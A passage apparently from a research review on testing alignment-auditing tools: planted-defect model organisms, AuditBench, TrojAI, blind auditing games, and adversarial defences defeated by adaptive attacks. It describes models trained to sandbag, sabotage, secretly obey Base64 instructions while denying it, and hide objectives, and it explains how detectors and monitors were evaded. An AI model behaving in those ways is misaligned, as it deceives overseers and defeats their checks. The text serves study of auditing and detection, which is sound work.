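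Szablewski and colleagues also trained 96 models by distillation, in which a clean "student" model learns from the replies of a "teacher" that has the defect. Each student had a different base model from its teacher. Investigators using an activation oracle found the defect in 16.3% of attempts on students of trained teachers, compared with 41.1% on directly trained models. The rate averaged 6.0% for students whose teachers had separate preference training, lower than the 10.8% for models with the defect mixed into ordinary training. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the special training texts have an unnatural style, which a student does not pick up because it is trained only on its teacher's ordinary replies. This makes distillation an easy way to build harder tests.

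Mixing in unrelated data did not reliably help. In eight comparisons with activation oracles, it clearly lowered the score in two, raised it in two and made little difference in four. This seems to contradict Minder and colleagues, but they kept the number of documents about the defect fixed, so some of their models also learned the defect less well as the mixture grew, whereas Szablewski and colleagues kept the strength of the behaviour fixed. Part of the drop in the earlier study may therefore reflect weaker defects. The comparison is imperfect, however, because Szablewski and colleagues used far fewer training examples, and about 36% of one of their mixing datasets consisted of duplicates.

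All these models are very small, and none of the defects is dangerous. The most realistic recipe changes only one stage of training, whereas a real defect might develop over several. A low score also does not prove that a recipe is realistic, since a model can be hard to audit for reasons unrelated to how real defects arise. The study does show that a tool's score on one recipe is a poor predictor of its score on another, even when the visible behaviour is the same.

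### Damaged and brittle organisms

Planting a defect can also harm a model's ordinary abilities. Researchers who compared existing organisms with their original models found that most did well on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, but followed instructions less well and predicted web text less accurately. The organisms' choices between options also became less consistent. Many developers check only that an organism still does well on standard tests such as MMLU, so they could easily miss this damage.

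Some of AuditBench's smaller Qwen models are visibly odd. When the researchers ran the document-trained ones without the instructions that identify them as the fictional assistant PRISM-4, 15.2% of 18,584 completions still mentioned PRISM-4 or its fictional maker. In a sample of 300 of these, 41% had no connection to the prompt, and about half of those also described the planted behaviour as established fact. The Qwen model that defers to users also used its reasoning format correctly only 56% of the time, compared with 100% for the original model, probably because the AuditBench team had trained these models in a format without reasoning.

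The Llama models behind AuditBench's main results seem to be in better condition. Sheshadri and colleagues tested three of them on four instruction-following benchmarks, and the models kept an average of 95.4% of the original's performance. But they sometimes wandered off topic or invented facts they could not know, such as PRISM-4's number of parameters. A detector could use any of these oddities to tell organisms from normal models without learning anything about the defects.

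Many planted defects also disappear easily, which is a problem for tools that train the target model further. One organism, based on Llama 3.3 70B, secretly obeys instructions written in Base64, a code that represents data as letters and digits, and denies doing so. It obeyed 81% of the hidden instructions and confessed less than 1% of the time. Researchers then trained it to admit factual errors, a technique meant to make models more honest in general. Confessions rose to 59%, but this overstates the technique's success, because the model now obeyed only 8% of the hidden instructions and also confessed on 28% of prompts that contained none.

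Most of the confessions were therefore false. The training had removed the behaviour and taught the model to say it had done something wrong. Training on 500 examples of ordinary instructions and answers, with nothing about honesty, removed the behaviour equally well. In a smaller test on a flattering model trained on synthetic documents, flattery fell from 22 of 25 replies to none.

This casts some doubt on the gain from general honesty training in Anthropic's November 2025 comparison. One of the comparison's five settings used organisms of this kind, and Anthropic did not report how often they still obeyed the hidden instructions after the training. Planted defects may be unusually fragile because they add new knowledge that is useless for any other task, so further training overwrites it. A false belief about a real event, that Ed Sheeran won a gold medal at the 2024 Olympics, lasted better,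 but its rate still fell from 77% to 29% after ordinary training.

### The fault in AuditBench's KTO data

Mistakes in the training data can leave traces too. After building the first version of AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues had a language model scan 11,060 audit transcripts for behaviour that nobody had planted. The scan found one reproducible problem. Some target models continued past the end of their reply and wrote an invented user message, often a reaction to that reply.

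This happened in 20.3% of the transcripts, and 2,235 of the 2,240 affected transcripts came from models trained against confession with KTO. On average, 11.2% of the KTO training pairs had a user's message where the assistant's reply should have been, and all of these were examples for the model to imitate. The models had learned from them to write the user's messages.

For the worst-affected model, 66.3% of 4,000 test responses contained an invented user message before the team corrected the data. After the correction, the scan flagged 0.6%, which the team inspected and found to be false alarms.

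The fault could have distorted comparisons between tools made before it was corrected. A detector might have recognised KTO models by their invented messages alone, and one of the benchmark's tools works by having the model write the user's side of the conversation, which the KTO models had learned to do from the faulty data. Developers of other benchmarks should scan their organisms for unplanned behaviour before comparing tools on them.

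### Controls, recipes and baselines

To separate defects from traces, the tester needs clean models that have been through the same kind of training as the defective ones. None of AuditBench's 56 models is clean, so the tester would have to add some. To match its document-trained models, for example, the tester could generate 40,000 documents in which PRISM-4 has a harmless habit, such as preferring metric units, then apply the same training against confession. The untouched original model is not a good enough control, as these invented results show:

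| Model | Flagged by tool A | Flagged by tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Original, no fine-tuning | 4% | 4% |
| Fine-tuned to have a harmless habit | 78% | 9% |
| Fine-tuned to have a defect | 85% | 60% |

The fine-tuned controls show that tool A mostly detects fine-tuning, while tool B responds to the defects. Comparing against only the original model makes tool A look better. The tester needs a fair number of controls, because a tool that raises no false alarms on 14 clean models could still have an underlying false-alarm rate of up to 19%, at 95% confidence. The tool or agent must also be able to report that it found nothing. AuditBench's agent always makes ten guesses, so it would name ten suspected behaviours even in a clean model.

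With ten guesses and a lenient judge, some successes may be lucky. The tester can measure this without running new audits, by scoring the guesses about one model against the defect of another. If guesses about models with quite different defects match "flattery" 30% of the time, a success rate of 40% on the flattering model is only 10 points above chance. Szablewski and colleagues used this kind of swap to set a noise floor for all their methods except steering. With sparse autoencoders, only one of 12 models scored above the floor on their main measure (0.062 against a floor of 0.057), so they left the method out of their main results.

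A test should use several recipes for each defect, including at least one that doesn't rely on narrow fine-tuning of a finished model. Few teams can rerun a large model's original training, but most can use distillation. The tester should measure how often each version shows the defect and adjust the training until the rates are similar, because otherwise a low score may only mean that the defect was weak. The tester should also report the tool's score on each recipe separately, since a good average may come entirely from the easiest recipe.

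Perplexity differencing is a good trivial baseline because it takes little compute, needs no access to activations and works on many organisms. Suppose it finds 50% of the planted defects in a benchmark and a new tool finds 60%. If the new tool succeeds on 95% of the models that perplexity differencing exposes and on 25% of the others, then 25% is the better guide to how it would do on a well-hidden defect. Even that may be too high, since the other models could have traces of a different kind. The same reasoning applies to activation differences.

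If a tool changes the target model, the tester should check that the defect is still there afterwards. For the Base64 organism, the tester should send new hidden instructions after the honesty training and count a confession only when the model has just followed one of them. A tool that removes a defect may be valuable, but the removal should not count as detection.

### Defects nobody planted

Even with all these controls, researchers chose and planted every defect in the test. The remaining check is to run the tool on models with defects that nobody planted. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of a US intelligence research programme on detecting trojans, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) found that models often develop weaknesses by learning shortcuts from their training data, such as always associating cows with grassy backgrounds. An attacker may be able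 to exploit these "natural trojans" just like planted ones.

Natural trojans complicate the scoring of clean controls, because "clean" normally means only that nobody planted anything. If a detector flags a clean image classifier because grass makes it predict "cow", the benchmark will count a false alarm, even though the weakness is real. The tester should first try to exploit the suspected trigger on new images, for example by putting grass behind horses and counting how many the classifier labels as cows. If the attack works, the tester should record the result separately, neither as a false alarm nor as the detection of a planted trojan. Reese and colleagues also report that some of the programme's methods can help find and fix such flaws.

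The same problem affects language models. Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove existing quirks from the Llama model they started with, so an agent may find a genuine problem other than the planted one and get no credit for it. An agent may also report a problem that does not exist, because the standard Llama 3.3 70B model sometimes outputs confessions to hidden goals that nobody gave it. A confession from a supposedly clean model needs checking against the model's behavior.

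AuditBench's KTO fault would make a good test because it was unintended, its cause is known, and the faulty models have corrected versions with the same planted defects and almost the same training. The tester could give a tool both versions of each model, without revealing which is which or what was wrong, and ask it to report any unwanted behaviour. Both versions would contain traces of narrow fine-tuning, so those traces could not explain a difference in the results. This would test the tool on only one, conspicuous type of defect.

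Testing a tool on known failures like this can show that it works on defects that weren't planted, but not how many defects it misses, because the test includes only failures that somebody has already noticed. Suppose a group of models has 100 real defects, of which 40 show up in ordinary use and 60 do not. If a tool finds 36 of the 40 and 6 of the 60, its true success rate is 42%. A test on known failures would include only the 40 and put the rate at 90%.

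The KTO fault shows how easily people can overlook even a visible defect. It appeared in a fifth of the audit transcripts, but the agents' task was to find the planted behaviour, and the team discovered the fault only when it later scanned the transcripts for anything else. A less frequent fault might have gone unnoticed and so never become a test case.

A tool's findings on an ordinary model have the same limitation. When perplexity differencing was used to compare Qwen3-4B-Instruct with its base model, many of the top completions were about Chinese law and politics, which suggests that the method can pick up a bias from ordinary training. The other Qwen models tested showed no such pattern. Without an independent answer, nobody can tell whether those models lack the bias or the method missed it.

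Using two tools helps a little, because the overlap between their findings gives a rough estimate of how many defects a model has. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population in the same way, by catching and marking some animals and then counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. If two auditing tools each find ten defects and eight are the same, the estimate is $10 \times 10 / 8$, or about 12 or 13 defects in total. But the formula is reliable only if the tools find defects independently. Auditing tools tend to find the same obvious defects and miss the same subtle ones, so the true number is probably higher.

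## Keeping test defects secret and limiting their use

Held-out defects and careful controls are useful only while the tool's developers don't know what the defects are. Testers have kept defects secret by running tools on a closed server, holding competitions with undisclosed defects, and asking people to audit a model without telling them its defect. Each method takes a lot of money, time or effort, and none keeps a defect usable forever.

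### A closed server

TrojAI, the US intelligence programme on trojan detection, used a closed server throughout. Research teams wrote detectors that take a trained model and return the probability that it contains a trojan. A separate group of testers, including the US standards agency NIST, trained the models and ran the server.

Each round had its own models, about half of them with trojans. Teams could download a training set, but the testers kept the test set on the server and used it for the official results. In most rounds they also kept a holdout set, on which they ran only the best detectors. The image round of February 2021 had 1,007 training models, 288 test models and 288 holdout models.

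A submission went through four steps:

1. The team packed its detector and all the software it needed into a container, a single file that runs the same way on any machine.
2. The server, which checked for new submissions about every ten minutes, downloaded the container.
3. It ran the detector on the test models with the network switched off, so the detector could not send anything out.
4. It posted the score on a public leaderboard and returned logs to the team, which then had to wait before submitting again.

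Reese and colleagues explain why the testers didn't just send the test models to the teams. People could have solved cases by hand, or worked out how the trojans behaved by looking at the models' inputs and outputs.

This approach mainly required labour and computing. Research code often needs its author's supervision to work, so teams had to make theirs run unattended, and the testers provided a second server with a few public models for debugging. The testers released 19,264 models over the whole programme and had another 28,235 left over that were either surplus or not accurate enough. A simple image classifier took 5 to 10 hours to train on one A100, a powerful graphics chip, so the February 2021 round alone would need roughly 8,000 to 16,000 hours.

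Today's auditing agents would be harder to test this way. AuditBench's agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, runs on outside servers. A test server with no network connection could not reach it, and a connected one would send out transcripts that may reveal the defect. The tester would need either an investigator model with downloadable weights or an agreement that nobody will keep the transcripts.

### Overfitting on the TrojAI leaderboard

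The testers later checked whether detectors had overfitted to the models in their own round. They compared the results of detectors from February 2021 on the training, test and holdout sets. They measured cross-entropy, which penalises confident wrong answers most heavily. A detector that always answers 50% scores 0.69, and a team beat the round by scoring below 0.345.

Three early submissions from the Perspecta-PurdueRutgers team did very well on the training models and badly on the test and holdout sets. The team's next version did worse on the training models but better on the other two sets, and beat the round. A team led by the research institute SRI showed a similar change in its last submission. So some submissions had overfitted to the public training models. But in the cases the testers examined, detectors did not do significantly better on the test set than on the holdout set, which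 suggests that repeated submissions had not fitted them to the test set.

This is encouraging, since teams saw a test score after every attempt, but the check could easily have missed two or three points of inflation. If a detector classifies 90% of models correctly, the difference between its accuracy on two sets of 288 models has a standard error of 2.5 points. Nobody can repeat the check on the programme's large language models, because those rounds had between 12 and 136 test models and no holdout set.

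The testers found a bigger problem when they ran detectors from the image rounds of August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021 on models from the other rounds. The best August detectors did only a little better than guessing on some of the later models. One team's December detectors did well on December's models but poorly on those from both other rounds, and SRI's February detectors did well only on February's. Perspecta-PurdueRutgers improved on models from other rounds, and its last detectors also did well on the August models and reasonably on the December ones. The testers had expected this progress because each new round exposed the teams to more kinds of model.

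Methods also transferred poorly between domains. NIST's *TrojAI Test and Evaluation Documentation* lists 27 dated rounds between June 2020 and December 2024, starting with image classifiers and moving on to language tasks, object detection, malware detection, reinforcement learning and finally large language models. Reese and colleagues report that a technique that worked on images often failed on language, and that teams needed a lot of work to adapt even when the general approach stayed the same. Methods that look for statistical oddities in a model's weights did best on small models and much worse on large, complex ones. A leaderboard limited to image classifiers would not have revealed these problems, even with a secret test set.

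Even within one domain, a test includes very few of the possible models. The testers estimated that the settings they could vary in the February 2021 round allowed about 900 million models, of which they had analysed about 300. That small fraction isn't a problem in itself, because a random sample of 300 is enough to estimate a detector's average accuracy to within a few points, just as a poll of 1,000 people can measure opinion in a large country.

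But such a sample can easily miss rare combinations of settings. If a detector always fails on one combination in a thousand, 300 random models have a 74% chance of including no example of it. The testers estimated that, in this round, the share of training images containing the trigger shifted detection accuracy by 8.4 points on average, while the model's architecture shifted it by about half a point.

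### A competition with secret triggers

*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a test that takes far fewer resources. The organisers used one ImageNet classifier with 16 trojans and disclosed 12 of them. Of these, four responded to a small patch, such as a smiley emoji, four to a style applied to the whole image, such as wood grain, and four to an ordinary object, such as a fork. The other four trojans also responded to objects, but the organisers kept those objects secret.

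For the disclosed trojans, contestants produced images or captions meant to help people pick the right trigger from eight options. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. With the best earlier method, people had picked the right trigger 49% of the time, and a team led by Jieun Yun set a new record. But contestants knew these triggers and could adjust their methods until the images looked right.

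Nobody could do that with the secret triggers, which were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. There were five entries. Yun's team and Angus Nicolson, who entered alone, guessed all four triggers. Two other entries had three right, and the fifth, which used an older method, had only the spoon.

With only four defects, luck could have played a part. A method that finds half of all such triggers would find all four one time in 16. If all five entries were that good and their results were independent, the chance of at least one perfect score would be 28%, but the chance of two would be only 3%. The two perfect scores are therefore fairly good evidence that these methods can find triggers of this kind.

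They are weaker evidence about other kinds. The secret triggers were all objects, like four of the disclosed ones. None was a style, the kind that contestants and earlier researchers found hardest to identify. Contestants apparently knew which answer each secret trigger produced, since the triggers are the only thing Casper and colleagues describe as revealed afterwards. If so, they knew that some object made the classifier answer "lawn mower" and had to find out which. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model would not know which answer to investigate, or whether the model had a trojan at all.

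Both entries with perfect scores compared the trojaned classifier with a clean one. Nicolson ranked concepts by how much more they affected the trojaned network than an ordinary ImageNet classifier, and Yun's team looked for differences between the predictions of trojaned and clean models. An auditor without a clean model could not use either method in this form. The rules also allowed contestants to find the secrets by any means, so the results depend on the person's skill as well as the tool, and a less skilled person might do worse.

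Adding four secret trojans to an existing benchmark takes little effort, but the organisers can use them only once. Casper and colleagues published the triggers after the competition, so that network can no longer be used for a secret test.

### Blind auditing games

In a blind auditing game, one group trains a model to have a defect, and another group tries to find the defect without knowing what it is. Marks and colleagues ran one for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), using the original version of the model that secretly seeks high scores from reward models. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the four teams found the hidden objective.

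The UK AI Security Institute and its partners set a harder task in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. A red team of three or four people trained two models to underperform deliberately and three harmless ones. A blue team of about the same size then had 160 person-hours to tell them apart. The rules tried to keep the blue team from succeeding for the wrong reasons:

- It could not see how the red team had trained the models, or try to work out which public models they came from.
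- It could not compare the five models with each other, because a real auditor would usually have only one.
- Anyone who learned something by accident had to say so.
- To win, it had to be at least 90% confident about each underperforming model and at most 50% about each harmless one, so it could not win by flagging everything.

The red team also gave two of the harmless models odd habits, such as switching languages while reasoning, so detecting fine-tuning alone would not have been enough.

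The blue team classified one of the five models correctly. It was confident that only the model named Cedar should be deployed, but Cedar was one of the two that underperformed. It put the chance of underperformance above 90% for all three harmless models. The organisers did not tell the team these results, but gave it another 80 person-hours and let it train the models. The team then correctly identified Cedar as underperforming and cleared one harmless model, but lost confidence in its correct judgement about the other underperforming model, so it finished with two of the five right.

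After the game, the researchers concluded that the blue team would probably have caught that other model if the team had found time to train it on a correct solution to one of the hacking tasks. They warn that such findings are weak evidence, and they are right, because someone who already knows where a model underperforms can go straight to the experiment that reveals it, while a blind auditor has to choose among dozens.

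In the saboteur game run by Treutlein and colleagues, the human auditor judged all five models correctly within the two hours allowed. But nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing, and the automated agent alone exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Individual transcripts contained clear evidence against the other two, but the agent lost it by summarising and averaging about 2,100 transcripts per audit. The human found it by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores.

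Scores of three out of four, two out of five and five out of five can't show which auditing methods are best, because the defects differed so much in difficulty. Each game also produced very little data for the work involved. The final UK game took up to 240 hours of auditors' time on five models, and the researchers say they cannot give statistical guarantees from it. Once the auditors know the answer, they cannot play the same game again.

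### Replacing human auditors with agents

Anthropic used agents as auditors because agents can replay a game, and because human auditors vary in skill and it is nearly impossible to recruit enough experts for a statistically meaningful result. The researchers changed the agent's tools between runs so they could measure how much each one helped. In the hidden-objective game, interpretability tools and a search engine for the model's training data helped most.

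The researchers built two more agents for other parts of an audit. One writes tests for a behaviour a researcher specifies, and in 88% of runs its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. The other holds hundreds of conversations with a model to look for worrying behaviour. It found seven of ten planted behaviours, although a person still had to read many transcripts.

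Marks (2025), in *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, proposed building a research field on such measurements, in which an auditing researcher's job is to build tools that raise an agent's success rate on a standard set of games. Marks points out that a single researcher could run the games several times during a project to check progress. Using a held-out game this way turns it into a development set.

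The person who writes the agent's instructions still remembers the defects, and Marks describes how this could bias a test. If a model was trained to sabotage its successor's training, the hardest part of auditing it is thinking of that possibility, since testing for it is fairly easy. A researcher who knows that the test includes this model might unintentionally write instructions that steer the agent towards looking for sabotage. The people who write the instructions should therefore not know the test defects. The tester could also show the instructions to an outsider and ask which defects they seem to be written for.

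Two other researchers criticised the proposal in comments on the essay. Richard Ngo argued that a bad metric is worse than none, because it leads people to improve a number instead of understanding the problem. Marks agreed with the general point but thought this metric could become a good one if researchers built better and more varied games.

Fabien Roger argued that building good model organisms is most of the work. Roger also argued that an auditing method tends to succeed on a given organism either almost always or almost never, so raising an agent's success rate from 50% to 60% matters much less than finding a method that obviously helps. Some of AuditBench's results fit this description. For example, successes on the model sceptical of AI regulation rose from 1 in 16 to 15 in 16.

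Looking only for large effects would also reduce inflation, because luck rarely turns 1 success in 16 into 15. But a large effect on one organism could still come from a tool built around that organism's defect. Roger was content for auditors to know the answer as long as they try not to cheat, but Marks's example shows why that may not be enough.

### When an agent has read the answers

Publishing a benchmark can reveal its answers to the agents as well as to developers. Sheshadri and colleagues released AuditBench's models, training data and full list of 14 behaviours. A language model later trained on text about PRISM-4, the fictional assistant that all these models play, could recognise the name as soon as the target gives it.

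An agent that had memorised the list of 14 behaviours could name ten of them in its ten guesses and be right 71% of the time without doing any auditing. The benchmark's own best tool reached 58.0%.

This almost certainly did not affect the published results, because Claude Haiku 4.5 came out before the paper. There also seems to be no published evidence that a later agent has exploited the list. But the risk will grow as testers move to newer agents, and it is greatest for agents that can search the web.

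Well-known real failures have the same weakness. Marks suggests testing agents on problems that were discovered only after a model's release, such as the extreme flattery by one version of GPT-4o. Many people wrote about that episode, so a recent agent may be able to guess the problem from the model's name alone.

The simplest way for testers to check for such leaks is to tell the agent that it is auditing PRISM-4, give it no access to the target model, and ask for its ten guesses. If those guesses are right more often than an older agent's, the newer agent has probably read about the benchmark. Testers can also put a filter between the agent and the target that replaces "PRISM-4" with another name in everything the agent reads. Changing the name in the target's own instructions would be riskier, because document-trained models show their defect only when told that they are PRISM-4.

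An agent might still recognise the benchmark from other details, so the most reliable check is to add new, unpublished defects. These invented success rates show how it works:

| | Published defects | New defects |
|---|---|---|
| Older agent | 45% | 38% |
| Newer agent | 70% | 40% |

The newer agent outscores the older one by 25 points on the published defects but by only 2 on the new ones, so most of its lead probably comes from having read the answers. Testing the newer agent alone wouldn't show this, because the new defects might be harder to find.

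### Secrecy against open replication

Keeping everything secret would prevent these leaks, but it would also prevent outsiders from checking the test. Because outsiders could download AuditBench's models, they were able to find the stray mentions of PRISM-4 and show that simple comparisons expose many of the defects. TrojAI's testers left some rounds out of a later analysis because the models contained errors or the teams had solved them too quickly. Users of a fully secret test would have to rely on its owner to find and admit such faults. Marks complained that the original auditing game had limited value for other researchers because nobody had yet made an open version of it.

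Secrecy is most useful before and during a test and openness afterwards, so a good compromise is to keep each defect secret for a limited time and then release everything about it, including the model, training data and audit transcripts. In the meantime, the tester can publish the training recipes and some older examples, much as TrojAI published a training set for each round. Developers then know what kind of test to expect without knowing its answers.

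The tester can also publish a cryptographic hash of the secret files before the test. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and any change to the file would almost certainly change the code. When the tester later releases the files, anyone can confirm they are the ones used in the test. A matching hash doesn't show that the defects were well chosen, so someone independent of the tool's developers should still review them in advance.

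### When to retire a defect

A team needs to decide before testing what will make a defect unfit for further use. The following rule covers the leaks described above:

| Event | What the tester does |
|---|---|
| Developers see an overall score for the test set | Counts it towards a limit fixed in advance |
| A developer learns what a defect is, or sees its transcripts or separate result | Moves the defect to that team's development set |
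| Someone publishes the defect | Retires it for all teams, and for all agents trained after that date |

The team can use the earlier formula for the effect of luck to limit how many overall scores it sees. Suppose it will accept 5 points of inflation, the tool finds half of all defects, and the scores of different versions correlate at 0.8. With 14 defects, the best of three versions will score about 5 points too high on average, so the team can see only three scores. With 56 different defects, it could see about 13. These limits are generous, because the formula ignores the extra inflation when developers use one score to decide what to try next. A method such as the reusable holdout could raise the limits, but only with far more defects.

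New defects take a lot of work to make. Marks estimates that the model organism for the original auditing game took 8 to 12 person-months, about 30% of which probably went into developing and testing the synthetic-document method. Making another of similar quality would now take 1.5 to 3 person-months. At that rate, replacing 14 defects at once would take 21 to 42 person-months. Automated pipelines like AuditBench's probably take much less work per defect, but someone still has to check that each model shows its defect and has no obvious faults.

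Replacing defects in small batches spreads out the work. A team could keep 12 secret defects, test its tool once a year, and then release the four oldest and add four new ones. By Marks's estimate, this would take 6 to 12 person-months a year. Each defect would contribute to three scores before its release, which is about as many as a set of this size allows. TrojAI's results suggest that each batch should include at least one new type of defect, because detectors that did well on familiar models often failed on unfamiliar ones.

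Scores from different years are not directly comparable, because the new defects may be easier or harder than the old ones. The tester should therefore also run the previous version of the tool, and an agent that can only chat, on each new set. Suppose last year's version scored 50% on the old set and this year's scores 40% on the new one. If last year's version scores only 30% on the new set, the tool has probably improved despite the lower score.

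## How image-classifier defences tuned to known attacks failed against new ones

Even a secret test can't show how a tool would perform against an opponent who had studied it. Image classification has the longest record of tests against such opponents. For about a decade, researchers have proposed defences against small malicious changes to images and tested them on the attacks known at the time. Other researchers have then studied the defences and designed new attacks against them. The fall from the original result to the new one measures how much the original was inflated, and it has often been very large.

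### Adversarial examples and threat models

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong. The change can be invisible. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) made an ImageNet classifier mislabel images by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel.

A claim that a model resists such attacks needs a threat model, which states what the attacker may change and what the attacker knows. Researchers usually limit the change by one of three measures:

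- $L_0$ is the number of pixels that differ.
- $L_2$ is the ordinary Euclidean distance between the two images.
- $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel.

A common limit for CIFAR-10 is an $L_\infty$ distance of 8/255, or about 0.031, which lets the attacker change every colour value by up to 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. Attackers, like auditing tools, can be black-box or white-box, and a white-box attacker also knows how the defence works.

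Most white-box attacks use the gradient, which is the slope of the model's error with respect to each pixel. The attack repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that raises the error:

$$x_{i+1} = \mathrm{Proj}\left(x_i + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(x_i, y)\right).$$

Here $L$ is the error on the correct label $y$, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\mathrm{Proj}$ pulls the image back inside the permitted limit. A model's robust accuracy is the share of attacked images it still labels correctly. A single attack gives only an upper limit on robust accuracy, because a better attack might fool the model on more images.

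### Blocking an attack without removing the weakness

A defence can stop this kind of attack without making the model harder to fool. Suppose a classifier's only input is an image's brightness $x$, and it labels the image "cat" when the score $0.45 - x$ is positive and "dog" otherwise. A cat picture has a brightness of 0.40, a dog picture has 0.70, and the attacker may change the brightness by up to 0.08. The score falls as $x$ rises, so the attack follows the slope by raising the cat picture's brightness from 0.40 to 0.48, and the classifier labels it "dog".

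One developer defends the classifier by rounding its score to +1 or −1. Another retrains it to move the boundary between cats and dogs from 0.45 to 0.55.

| Classifier | Slope at the cat picture | Where the attack ends | Answer there | Answer at 0.48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −1 | 0.48 | Dog | Dog |
| Rounded score | 0 | 0.40 | Cat | Dog |
| Boundary moved to 0.55 | −1 | 0.48 | Cat | Cat |

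Both defences cut the original attack's success to zero, so testing with that attack cannot distinguish them. But rounding only flattens the slope, so the attack has no direction to follow and stays where it started. The boundary is still at 0.45, and an attacker who tries a brightness of 0.48 directly, or follows the slope of the unrounded score, will succeed as easily as before.

### Defensive distillation

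Papernot and colleagues proposed defensive distillation in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015). It cut an attack's success rate from 95.89% to 0.45% on one dataset and from 87.89% to 5.11% on another. The method works as follows:

1. Train a network whose class scores are divided by a large number $T$, called the temperature, before the last step turns them into probabilities.
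2. Record its probabilities for every training image, such as an 80% chance that a digit is a 7 and a 20% chance that it is a 1.
3. Train a second network on those probabilities, again dividing its scores by $T$.
4. Use the second network without the division.

To make up for the division in training, the second network learns scores about $T$ times larger than normal. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) found that a temperature of 100 raised the average total size of the scores from 5.8 to 482. Scores that large make the probabilities almost exactly 0 or 1, which flattens the slope much as rounding does. With two classes, increasing the difference between their scores from 5 to 500 reduces the slope of the probability from about 0.007 to about $10^{-217}$, which an ordinary computer calculation treats as zero.

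The known attack also gave equal weight to changes whether or not they mattered to the final answer, a flaw that larger scores made worse. Carlini and Wagner corrected for the larger scores and made two other small modifications to the attack. It then succeeded on 96.4% of images, altering 4.7% of the pixels on average. The modified attack succeeded 86% of the time on an ordinary network, so distillation had given no protection, although they had designed the modifications with distilled networks in mind.

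*On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (2016) had meanwhile shown that distillation also worked against a second known attack, cutting its success rate from 88% to below 1.5%. This second result was weaker evidence for the defence than it seemed, because both attacks relied on slopes that distillation had distorted. The three new attacks in Carlini and Wagner's longer 2016 paper succeeded on every image tested.

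### Ten detectors that missed new attacks

Some researchers gave up on labelling altered images correctly and tried to detect them instead. These detectors are the image defences most like auditing tools, since they only have to raise an alarm. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors from seven papers against attackers with three levels of knowledge. One attacker did not know there was a detector, one knew the detection method but did not have the trained detector, and one knew everything about the detector.

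Six of the ten detectors did significantly worse than their developers had believed, even against an attacker who knew nothing about them, because Carlini and Wagner used a stronger general attack. One of the six, which reads the classifier's internal activations much as a linear probe does, caught 99% of images from simple attacks. On the stronger attack, the best version Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% and also flagged 28% of normal images. They found this detector hard to train, so their version may have been worse than the original.

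The attacker who knew everything about the detectors evaded all ten. Five detectors added no protection, three forced the attacker to make slightly larger changes to the images, and two helped only on simple datasets. Hiding the trained detector did not help much either. For one detector, Carlini and Wagner trained a copy on different data and attacked the copy. Of the resulting images, 98% also fooled the original, the same success rate as against a classifier with no detector.

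Another detector relied on a quirk of its test data. It checked for unusual patterns in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and found a clear difference between normal and altered images. The difference came from the border pixels. MNIST digits sit in the middle of a larger frame, so the border pixels of a normal image are nearly always exactly zero, and typical attacks change them slightly. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10 photographs, which have no such border. An auditing tool that detects traces of narrow fine-tuning has the same fault.

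The study also shows how easily a tester can stop too early. One detector adds randomness to the classifier and checks whether its answers vary. It caught 60% of the altered images in Carlini and Wagner's first attack, and would have looked fairly robust if they had published that result. They then worked out that the attack was optimising a badly scaled quantity, changed that quantity, and got past the detector.

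### Obfuscated gradients in 2018

By 2018, developers routinely tested their defences against attacks that take many gradient steps. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Their developers had claimed white-box robustness for all nine but had not proved it mathematically. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning that their design gave attacks no useful slope to follow. New attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partly, while staying within the limits that each defence's developers had set for attackers.

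Defences obfuscate gradients in three ways. Some include a step with no usable slope, like the rounding in the cat example. Others add randomness, so the slope on one run does little to predict the slope on the next. The rest pass the image through a computation so long that the slope becomes too small or too large to use.

Thermometer encoding, one of the seven, replaces each colour value with a string of ones and zeros. Its developers wrote an attack for it and trained the model on the images the attack produced, a method called adversarial training. The model kept 80% accuracy against that same attack. A new attack by Athalye and colleagues cut this to 30%, whereas adversarial training without the encoding gives about 50%. The encoding therefore lowered the model's accuracy under attack by about 20 points, although it had raised the published score by about 30.

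The developers' own results contained a clue. When they attacked a different model and tried the altered images on theirs, its accuracy fell to 67%, lower than the 80% under direct attack. An attacker who can see the model should never do worse than one who can't, so the direct attack had to be faulty. Athalye and colleagues list this among five signs of obfuscated gradients:

- A single large step fools the model more often than many small ones.
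- Black-box attacks work better than white-box attacks.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some images.
- Random guessing finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none.
- Raising the permitted change does not raise the attack's success.

A defence can pass all five checks and still have the problem. But the checks are useful because a tester can run them without knowing which attack would work.

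### Thirteen defences that developers had tried to break

An adaptive attack is designed for a particular defence, using knowledge of how it works. Almost no developers tested their defences this way in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. To find out whether better testing had led to better defences, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked thirteen recent ones, twelve for images and one for speech recognition. They got past all of them, as they report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*.

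These are some of the results on CIFAR-10:

| What the defence does | Accuracy in the developers' tests | Accuracy under the new attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps only the largest activations in each layer, with adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Combines networks trained on different yes-or-no tasks | 57% | Below 5% |
| Trains several networks to disagree about wrong answers | 48.4% | 0% |
| Blends each image with others before classifying it | About 57% | 43.9% |
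| Adds a separately trained detector for each class | 30% | 11% |
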